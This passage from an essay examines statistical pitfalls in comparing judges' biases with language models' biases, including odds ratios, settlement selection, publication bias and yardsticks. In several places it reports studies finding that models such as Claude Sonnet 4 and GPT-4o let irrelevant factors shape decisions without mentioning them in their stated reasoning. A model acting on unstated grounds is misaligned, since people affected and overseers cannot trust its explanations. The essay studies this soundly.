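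Adding the strength of the case to a regression on the court records would bring the odds ratio back up to 9, even though strength is unrelated to who wore a suit. Two studies of the same court can therefore report different odds ratios just because one adjusts for more facts. The percentage-point difference does not have this problem, because the overall difference is the average of the differences in the two groups.

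The gap between paired and pooled odds ratios can matter for small effects too. In the earlier invented rerun of 1,000 bail files, 60 defendants were released only when wearing the suit and 40 only when wearing the tracksuit, so the paired odds ratio is 1.5. The pooled odds ratio, calculated from release rates of 56 and 54 percent, is 1.08.

### Close cases and the whole docket

A factor can usually change the probability of a decision more when the case is close. If a factor doubles the odds of release, a defendant's chance of release rises from 50 to 67 percent, a gain of 17 points. A defendant who starts at 90 percent gains about 5 points, and one who starts at 99 percent gains about half a point.

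Experimenters often choose close cases, because a case that every judge decides the same way reveals little about influence. The war crimes appeal is an extreme example. In the real case, as Posner and Saran describe it, the tribunal's Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the defendant's help had not been specifically directed at the crimes. In a different case in 2014, the same chamber held that the law did not require specific direction. Because the 37-point effect of sympathy was measured on a question that divided the tribunal, it does not predict the size of the effect in ordinary appeals.

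To estimate the effect on a whole docket, a researcher has to weight the effect in each kind of case by how common that kind is:

overall effect = share of close cases × effect in close cases + share of other cases × effect in other cases

If a factor has a 20-point effect in the closest tenth of the docket and none elsewhere, the overall effect is 2 points. An experiment using only close cases and a study of the court's full records could therefore both be right even if their estimates differ tenfold.

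### How settlement changes the share of close cases

Many judges say that hard cases are rare, at around one in ten. The settlement model that Fischman describes suggests they should be more common in court. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the workings of this model, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. The plaintiff and the defendant each estimate the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if

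Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

where Pₚ is the plaintiff's estimate and P_d the defendant's, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of settling, and J is the amount of damages.

In this model, each side judges the strength of the case with some error, and an error of a given size changes its estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning most when the case is close. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the legal borderline and the defendant thinks it is one standard error weaker, their estimates are 50 and 16 percent. If the plaintiff thinks it is two standard errors below the borderline and the defendant thinks it is three, their estimates are about 2 and 0.1 percent. If going to trial adds costs equal to a tenth of the damages, the first pair would go to trial because their estimates differ by 34 points, and the second pair would settle because theirs differ by only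 about 2.

If close disputes reach judgment more often than others, a factor's average effect can be much larger in a court's judgments than across all disputes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 disputes are close, and that half of the close disputes but only a tenth of the others reach judgment. The court then decides 50 close cases and 90 others, so 36 percent of its judgments are in close cases. A factor with a 20-point effect in close cases and none elsewhere has an average effect of about 7 points in those judgments. If all 1,000 disputes had reached judgment, the average would have been 2 points.

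Actual selection is more complicated. Priest and Klein believed that about 99 percent of US disputes settled, but Klerman and Lee put the US figure at around two-thirds and say it is often 20 percent or lower in other countries. The parties also differ in what they know. If defendants know whether they are at fault and plaintiffs do not, defendants who are at fault tend to settle and the rest tend to fight, so the cases that reach judgment may be clear wins for the defendant.

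Klerman and Lee cite evidence of this pattern in medical malpractice claims. Experts who reviewed the files of settled and litigated claims found that 10 percent of those involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one. In another study, of New York City claims, Klerman, Lee and a colleague found almost no difference in value between settled and litigated cases. Researchers therefore have to check court by court whether settlement leaves a court with more close cases. The model is of little use for decisions that the parties cannot settle, such as those on asylum.

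Votes on appeal panels give some information about how many cases are hard, if we assume that judges disagree in easy cases only when one of them makes a clear error. Votes in labour and environmental cases in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., are consistent with 90 percent of cases being easy and clear errors in 1 percent of decisions. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, judges disagreed so widely that there must have been many hard cases, many clear errors or both. Assuming that a tenth of cases are hard could therefore be about right for the first court but badly wrong for the second.

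### The base rate of unstated grounds

The base rate of an outcome, such as the share of asylum claims that judges grant, does not show how many decisions depended on an unstated ground. A judge who grants 17 percent of claims might decide every claim on the stated grounds, or might refuse many applicants because of their manner.

Even when a factor's effect is known, the share of cases it decides depends on the denominator. If we take the original temperature estimate at face value and assume that extra warmth never helps an applicant, about 1,641 of 10,000 applications would succeed on an ordinary day and 1,534 on a day 10°F warmer. The heat would then decide 107 cases, which is 1.1 percent of all applications, 6.5 percent of the grants on an ordinary day and 1.3 percent of the refusals on the warmer day. The last figure is the least likely to appear in an abstract, but it is the one a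 lawyer needs to judge how likely it is that a rejected client would have been granted asylum if not for the heat.

Rerun results need a further adjustment because the researcher adds the factor to every file, while real files may rarely contain it. In the loan experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. If only one real application in 50 mentioned such a religion, the bank's overall approval rate would rise by 0.074 points, or about 7 extra approvals per 10,000 applications. The effect on those applicants would still be 3.7 points, which is the more relevant figure for a discrimination claim.

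Totals across factors are harder still to work out, because several factors may decide the same case. If ten factors each decide 3 percent of cases, the share decided by at least one of them could be anywhere from 3 percent, with complete overlap, to 30 percent, with none. Testing an eleventh factor can raise this total but not lower it. A statement that some percentage of decisions depended on an unstated ground therefore means little without a list of the grounds tested.

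### Which factors researchers test

Researchers tend to test factors they already suspect, and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), for example, examines two biases chosen for their relevance and the lack of earlier studies. One is the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people. Choosing important biases is sensible, but the average effect of factors chosen this way is weak evidence about the effects of factors in general.

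Selective publication also inflates the reported effects. Suppose researchers test 100 factors, of which ten have a true effect of 3 percentage points and 90 have none, and publish only significant results. The standard error of each estimate might be 1.5 points with court records and 0.5 points with a large rerun. The corrected threshold in the table is the usual 5 percent divided by 100.

| | Records, 5% threshold | Records, corrected threshold | Reruns, corrected threshold |
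|---|---|---|---|
| Real effects found, out of 10 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| False alarms, out of 90 | 4.5 | less than 0.1 | less than 0.1 |
| Average published size of the real effects | 4.2 points | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |

Without the correction, almost half of the published effects are false. The correction removes the false alarms, but with data as imprecise as these records, it also removes most of the real effects and nearly doubles the apparent size of any that remain. It works well only when the estimates are precise. Automated searches of models, like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues, can reach that precision because additional reruns are easy to do, although the number of available files still limits them.

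Another way to correct for chance is to count the significant results. For Phi 4, 39 of the 65 labels that Hu and colleagues varied had a significant effect. If one in ten labels with no real effect came out significant by chance, about 36 of the 65 had a real effect, or more if the test missed some. For LFM 40B, which had 12 significant labels, the same calculation gives about 6. The calculation isn't possible for a court-records study that reports one significant factor without saying how many were tested.

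A systematic search could find a different number of biases in the same model depending on which labels it tests. Hu and colleagues took their labels from theories of judicial fairness and found more pronounced biases on demographic labels than on others. Roodman concluded that somebody in the process of producing the temperature study filtered the results. This is less of a concern when researchers publish every factor they tested, including those that showed no effect.

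### The spread between judges as a yardstick

Labels such as "medium effect" do not indicate whether an effect matters in a courtroom. It is more natural to compare the effect with how much the outcome depends on which judge hears the case. Spamann makes this comparison for asylum cases, where even the original 1.1-point temperature effect was only about a twentieth of the 20-point spread among the middle half of judges.

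*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) applies this measure to sentencing, comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper's abstract concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges because they are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

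That conclusion does not follow, because a model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence but further from the right one. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 7 years differs from it by only one year. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by 2.8 on average. As the abstract states, nobody knows the correct sentence, so closeness to the average cannot show whether the model or the judges are more accurate.

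A model whose sentences vary little can still be biased. It could add six months to the sentence of every member of one ethnic group and still vary much less than the judges. The consistency finding is useful here mainly because it describes how much sentences vary among judges given the same file, which court records cannot normally show.

For yes-or-no decisions, court records give only a range for how often two judges would disagree on the same case, so that rate is an imprecise benchmark for other influences. In Fischman's example, seven judges have rates of favourable decisions ranging from 10 to 60 percent, and two of them picked at random would disagree in between 21 and 50.5 percent of cases. A factor that decides 5 percent of cases could therefore matter anywhere from about a tenth to about a quarter as much as the choice of judge.

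This measure also understates bias in inconsistent courts. If judges disagree widely, a bias against one group looks small relative to their disagreement, even though applicants in that group face the bias in addition to the chance of which judge hears their case.

### Legal facts as a yardstick

A researcher can also express a factor's effect as the change in a legally relevant fact that would have the same effect. If a tracksuit raises the chance of detention by 2 percentage points and each missed court date raises it by 8, the tracksuit has a quarter of the effect of a missed date. A judge or legislator can understand that without knowing statistics. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare grooming with the violence of the alleged crime in this way.

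This yardstick is also more consistent across close and clear cases. Suppose a tracksuit doubles the odds of detention and a missed court date quadruples them. In odds, the tracksuit counts for half as much as a missed date in every case, because doubling twice is the same as quadrupling once. In percentage points, the tracksuit's effect is more than thirty times as large for a defendant with an even chance of detention as for one with a 99 percent chance.

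The comparison requires a good estimate of the legal fact's own effect. A researcher can get one from a model by adding or removing a missed court date in the file and rerunning it. In court records, missed dates occur alongside other things that judges notice, so both parts of the ratio may be wrong. Spamann notes that asylum grant rates vary even more between nationalities than between judges. Nationality is relevant to the risk of persecution, but a difference in grant rates between two nationalities also reflects the applicants' lawyers, their evidence and the courts where they apply.

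The ratio also fails if the decision-maker does not respond to the law as expected. In the war crimes appeal, switching the precedent changed GPT-4o's rate by 22 points and switching the defendant changed it by 6. If the 6 points were not chance, the defendant counted for about a quarter as much as the precedent. For the 31 judges, the estimated effects were 35 points for the defendant and 15 points in the wrong direction for the precedent, so no amount of precedent is equivalent to sympathy. An experimenter would need to vary both the sympathetic details and a legal fact that judges reliably respond to, such as whether the defendant knew about the crimes.

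## Conditions for putting judges and models on one scale

Someone who compares a language model's bias with that of judges usually relies on an argument like this:

1. Changing some factor shifts the model's decisions by X points.
2. Changing some factor shifts the judges' decisions by Y points.
3. X and Y measure the same thing.
4. X is no larger than Y, so the model is no worse than the judges.

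Readers can look up X and Y, but the third step often goes unstated. It holds only if the two studies match in five respects:

- The factor is the same, and equally strong. A sentence about remorse is a weaker influence than a whole life story.
- The cases come from the same population, with the same mix of close and clear ones.
- The estimand is the same. A net effect in one study can't be compared with a flip rate in the other.
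- The units of variation are comparable. Many runs of one model describe that model, while many judges describe a group whose members may react differently.
- The test of disclosure is the same, which means the same kind of text read by the same standard.

### A loan model and a war crimes appeal

Results for judges and models may not be directly comparable. In the studies described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. US federal judges upheld an unsympathetic defendant's war crimes conviction 45 percentage points more often than a sympathetic one's, and none of them mentioned sympathy. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the judges were twelve times as biased as the model and less open about it.

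| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | A sentence about the applicant's religion | A different defendant, with another nationality, political career and attitude to the war |
| Cases | 2,500 synthetic loan applications | One appeal, on a question that had divided the tribunal |
| Estimand | Net effect | Net effect |
| Units | One model, one response to each version | About 30 judges, one decision each |
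| Text checked for disclosure | The model's reasoning on both versions of a file | One paragraph from each judge |

The results for judges and models share only an estimand. The judges' figure is also out of date. In the corrected data, the difference is 37 points, or 35 by regression, with an interval from 8 to 61.

Swapping a whole defendant changes far more than adding a sentence does, which probably makes the judges' gap larger. Choosing a close case probably does too. Many of the loan applications were clear cases, since the decision differed in only about 14 percent of pairs. If all those differences came from applications on which the model was almost undecided, about 28 percent of the applications would be of this kind, because two runs on such an application would disagree about half the time. Religion would then have shifted approvals among them by about 13 points, and the judges'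 gap would be about three times the model's instead of twelve times. A real bank might receive more or fewer close applications than this synthetic set contains.

The difference in units doesn't bias the comparison, but it changes what the margins of error mean. The model's interval, about 2 to 5 points, covers variation across loan applications but not across models, while the judges' interval covers variation across judges but not across appeals. Posner and Saran say that even their own comparison of GPT-4o with judges is "not apples to apples", because their p-values for the model describe how stable one model is.

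Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as a bias only if the model's rate of citing it falls within a 30 percent limit, so every disclosure rate they publish for a bias is low. The other six models they tested cited religion too often for it to qualify. The 12.4 percent therefore comes from the least open of the seven models on this factor, and it makes models in general look less candid than they are.

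Other features of the test make Claude look more candid. The test counts a pair as disclosing if either of its two responses contains a citation, so the rate for a single response could be as low as 6.2 percent. The program that looked for citations agreed with human readers 84 percent of the time and tended to find citations that they did not. The judges' short paragraphs left less room for disclosure than a chain of thought does. Sympathy probably changed only about eleven of the judges' decisions, so a true disclosure rate of 12.4 percent could easily have produced no mentions of it.

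The judges and the model were compared on different factors and different cases, and both mismatches exaggerate the judges' gap relative to the model's. Nobody knows by how much, so either gap might be larger in a fair comparison.

### Many small findings and a few large ones

Arcuschin and colleagues found more than 50 unverbalized biases in seven models, and no similar list exists for judges. Tests on models can detect smaller effects than experiments with judges, so this difference doesn't show that models are more biased. Suppose that 20 irrelevant factors each shift the decisions of both a model and judges by 3 points. A test on 2,500 paired files would detect nearly all 20 in the model, while experiments with 61 judges per factor would detect about one, roughly the number expected by chance if no factor had any effect.

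Arcuschin and colleagues give a better reason to worry about small gaps. They argue that a shift of 3 to 5 points affects tens of thousands of decisions once many organisations use the model. But this argument depends on how widely people use the model, and it applies equally to a bias that most judges share.

A few famous large estimates, such as the 65-point fall before meal breaks, do not show that judges are worse than models. With 31 judges, only estimates of about 27 points or more are statistically significant. Later results have mostly been smaller. The grant rate fell by about 30 points in new parole data, and the simple difference due to sympathy was 4 points in the car accident experiment.

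Picking striking examples can also make models look worse. Swapping the invented dates on two texts moved GPT-4o's preference for the first text by 30 points, and none of its justifications mentioned the dates. Comparing that with the 4 points from the car accident case would suggest that models are seven times as biased as judges.

Selection also affects the estimates for models, though less. Arcuschin and colleagues write that their effect sizes "should be read as lower bounds" because their strict tests suppress borderline results. The number of biases they found is a lower bound for that reason, but a strict threshold tends to inflate the average size of the effects that pass it.

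### The same judges on paper and in court

An experiment and a study of real decisions can give different answers even when both look only at judges. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 San Diego judges eight short robbery files each and asked what bail they would set. The files independently varied the defendant's local ties, his criminal record, and the amounts the prosecutor and defence lawyer recommended. Observers then recorded the same information, along with the type of crime, at 106 real bail hearings before five of these judges.

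Local ties had the most influence on bail decisions made from the case files. In court, the judges mainly followed the prosecutor's recommendation, and ties and criminal record had no detectable further effect once the analysis included both lawyers' recommendations. Ebbesen and Konecni also analysed 63 hearings whose facts matched those used in the files. Their published averages and estimates imply the following differences in bail.

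| Change | Written files | 63 matched hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak instead of strong local ties | +$1,100 | +$500 |
| A criminal record instead of none | +$600 | about $0 |
| Highest instead of lowest prosecutor's recommendation | +$1,000 | +$2,300 |

The estimated effect of local ties in the matched hearings was $500, nearly half the effect in the written cases, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Ebbesen and Konecni describe this as "virtually no effect," but a smaller effect in court is at least as plausible as none.

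The judges may have behaved differently because they knew that a student was surveying them. Ebbesen and Konecni suggest that they might have stressed local ties to appear unbiased. But the method also changed with the setting, since the court results come from a regression on observed cases. Prosecutors in court asked for more when the crime was more serious, whereas the prosecutor's figure in the written files was unrelated to the facts. Judges who seemed to follow the prosecutor in court may therefore have been reacting to the crime. Adding the seriousness of the crime to the analysis of the matched hearings made no difference, but the analysis grouped seriousness into only three broad categories. The 13 judges who were not observed in court might also have behaved differently from the five who were.

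MacCoun (2005) discusses the same problem for juries in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*. A factor might matter more in a mock trial than in a real one, matter in only one of them, or have opposite effects. He sees no good theoretical reason to expect differences in kind rather than degree. Some experiments had found mock jurors more lenient than people who believed they were deciding a real case, some had found them less lenient, and some had found no difference. The bail results for ties and prosecutors are differences of degree, but they were large enough to change which factor ranked first.

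MacCoun does not consider real verdicts a safer standard, since they can mislead about what influenced the jury. Juries' seemingly larger awards against wealthy defendants, for example, apparently result from differences between corporations and individuals other than wealth. He recommends combining several imperfect methods.

### Giving judges and models the same materials

Posner and Saran's repetition of the war crimes appeal comes closest to meeting the five conditions. GPT-4o received nearly the same materials as the judges and, like them, wrote a paragraph of reasons, which Posner and Saran coded by the rules they used for the judges. They also adjusted for length, since GPT-4o wrote 145 words on average and the judges wrote 93. GPT-4o mentioned the precedent far more often than the judges did, but the rates per 100 words are almost equal.

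In their regression, the unsympathetic defendant had an effect of 35 points on the judges and −6 points on GPT-4o. These effects differ by 41 points, with an interval from 11 to 71, so GPT-4o did not react to the defendants as the judges did. It is less certain that the judges reacted more strongly, because the sizes of the two effects, ignoring direction, differ by 29 points, with an interval from roughly −1 to 59.

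*Silicon Formalism* follows the same approach for the car accident case and defines an error as the original experimenters did. Each comparison covers a single dispute. Comparing gaps across a docket would require many judges to decide many files, and few judges have the time.

A model used in place of judges may show effects that real judges would not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace people with models. In a set of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they exaggerated effect sizes.

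GPT-4o was poor at simulating judges. Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 US federal judges would uphold the conviction in each version of the appeal. It answered 18 (72 percent) for three versions and 17 (68 percent) for the fourth, while the real rates ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

Hullman and colleagues prefer to correct a simulation with a smaller sample of human decisions. In its simplest form, the correction is

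estimated gap for judges = simulated gap on all files + (judges' gap − simulated gap, on the files that judges also decided)

Suppose the simulated gap is 2 points across 5,000 files. On 60 of these files, chosen at random, real judges show a gap of 8 points and the simulation shows a gap of 3. The corrected estimate is 2 + (8 − 3) = 7 points. The correction removes the simulation's bias on average, but it adds little precision unless the simulation tracks the judges' decisions well. GPT-4o's four predictions suggest that the gain in precision would be small.

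### Rerunning a real docket

Researchers could also make the model's cases more like a court's by drawing them from a real docket. Hu and colleagues, for example, sampled 1,100 judgments from a collection of 15,919 Chinese legal documents. Even then, a rerun normally adds the factor to every file, while a comparison of court records often estimates the factor's effect on the people who had it.

Suppose a tracksuit raises the chance of detention by 6 points in theft cases and 1 point in violent ones, and the docket is half theft and half violence. Rerunning every file gives an average effect of 3.5 points. If 80 percent of tracksuit wearers are charged with theft, the average effect on them is 5 points (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1). A study of the records could therefore give 5 points and a rerun 3.5, even if neither contained an error. To make the results match, the researcher has to weight each rerun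 file by how often defendants in similar cases wear tracksuits.

Hu and colleagues compare their models' biases with those of real courts only by direction. For example, when rural household registration affected the models' sentences, it tended to lengthen them, and an earlier study had found a similar penalty in Chinese courts. Comparing the sizes of the biases may also be possible, because 13 of the labels come from the original collection and the judgments contain the real sentences. A researcher could estimate the effect of registration on the courts' sentences by regression and on a model's sentences by rerunning the same cases. Both estimates would cover the same factor and cases, but only the courts' estimate would be open to omitted-variable bias.

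### Analysing a model's decisions as court records

One way to find out how much that difference matters is to use both methods on the same model:

1. Have the model decide every file in a docket once, without changing anything.
2. Give an analyst the decisions and only those facts that a court database would contain. The analyst estimates the factor's effect as if a judge had made the decisions.
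3. Change the factor in every file and rerun it, several times if the model's answers vary. This gives the true effect on the same files, apart from random variation.
4. Subtract the true effect from the analyst's estimate. The difference is the error of the court-records method.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe a well-known check of this kind in economics. In 1986, Robert LaLonde studied a training programme that had admitted people with very poor job prospects at random. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The new estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. The groups were very different to begin with, since men in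 one survey had earned about $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the experiment.

Dehejia and Wahba later came close to the experimental result for some of the men by using only survey members who resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods sometimes work. When they reanalysed the data, several modern methods gave similar estimates once the groups were comparable. But tests on earlier earnings, which the training could not have affected, suggested that the groups still differed in ways the data did not capture. Several regressions on court records might likewise agree with one another and all be wrong.

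In the design for models, reruns would take the place of LaLonde's experiment. They would also provide an estimate for each file as well as an average. The researcher could hide one fact after another from the analyst to see which omissions distorted the analyst's estimates most.

Nobody appears to have done this with a docket of court cases, but there are closely related studies. In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham and colleagues had people rewrite restaurant reviews with one feature changed, to measure directly how that feature affected a model's predictions. They used these measurements to test other ways of estimating the effect, including a simple comparison of reviews with and without the feature.

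Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built similar tests from synthetic texts, including CVs for a model to screen. Methods that compared similar texts did best overall but left much room for improvement. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, come closest to the full design. They had language models generate thousands of datasets in which they knew each individual's outcome with and without a treatment, and tested standard methods on them. Methods designed to estimate causes did better than others, but even the best had trouble estimating effects on individuals. But the data were invented, and a real docket may contain different patterns.

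An error measured on a model may not apply to judges. In the invented bail court described earlier, half the defendants in tracksuits had missed a court date, compared with a quarter of those in suits. Suppose the database omits missed dates. If a missed date raises the model's detention rate by 40 points, the analyst will overstate the effect of clothes by 10 points (0.25 × 40). If it raises a judge's rate by only 20 points, the overstatement is 5 points. Subtracting the model's error from the estimate for that judge would overcorrect by 5 points. Repeating the exercise with many models that weigh the facts differently would give a range of plausible errors, but it would still miss errors that arise before a case reaches judgment, such as those caused by settlements.

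### Ranking and bounding without a common unit

If two gaps have no common unit, a researcher can still compare the order in which factors matter. Toker and colleagues propose a measure called order-faithfulness, which is essentially how often two sets of scores agree, across every pair of factors, on which factor has the larger effect.

In the San Diego study, the order of influence on paper was local ties, prosecutor, and criminal record. In the matched hearings, it was prosecutor, local ties, and criminal record. The two orders agree on two of the three pairs, so the score is 67 percent. In the war crimes appeal, the defendant had a larger effect on the judges than the precedent did, but the reverse was true for GPT-4o, so the score for that single pair is zero.

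A ranking like this can show that the order of factors by influence differs between a judge and a model, but not which of the two a given factor affects more. If every factor affected a model's decisions ten times as strongly as it affects judges' decisions, the model would still get a perfect score, because the order would be the same.

Bounds can sometimes show which gap is larger. Suppose a defendant's character matters only in close cases, and that the war crimes appeal is a typical close case. The effect on a whole docket is the share of close cases multiplied by between 8 and 61 points. If one case in ten is close, the effect is 0.8 to 6.1 points. The model's interval for religion, about 2.2 to 5.2 points, lies within that range, so either gap could be larger. The judges' gap would be clearly larger only if more than 65 percent of cases were close, and clearly smaller only if fewer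 than 4 percent were.

These bounds correct for the choice of a close appeal, but they still compare a defendant's character with a loan applicant's religion. For a fair comparison, a researcher would have to vary the same factor for both the judges and the model.
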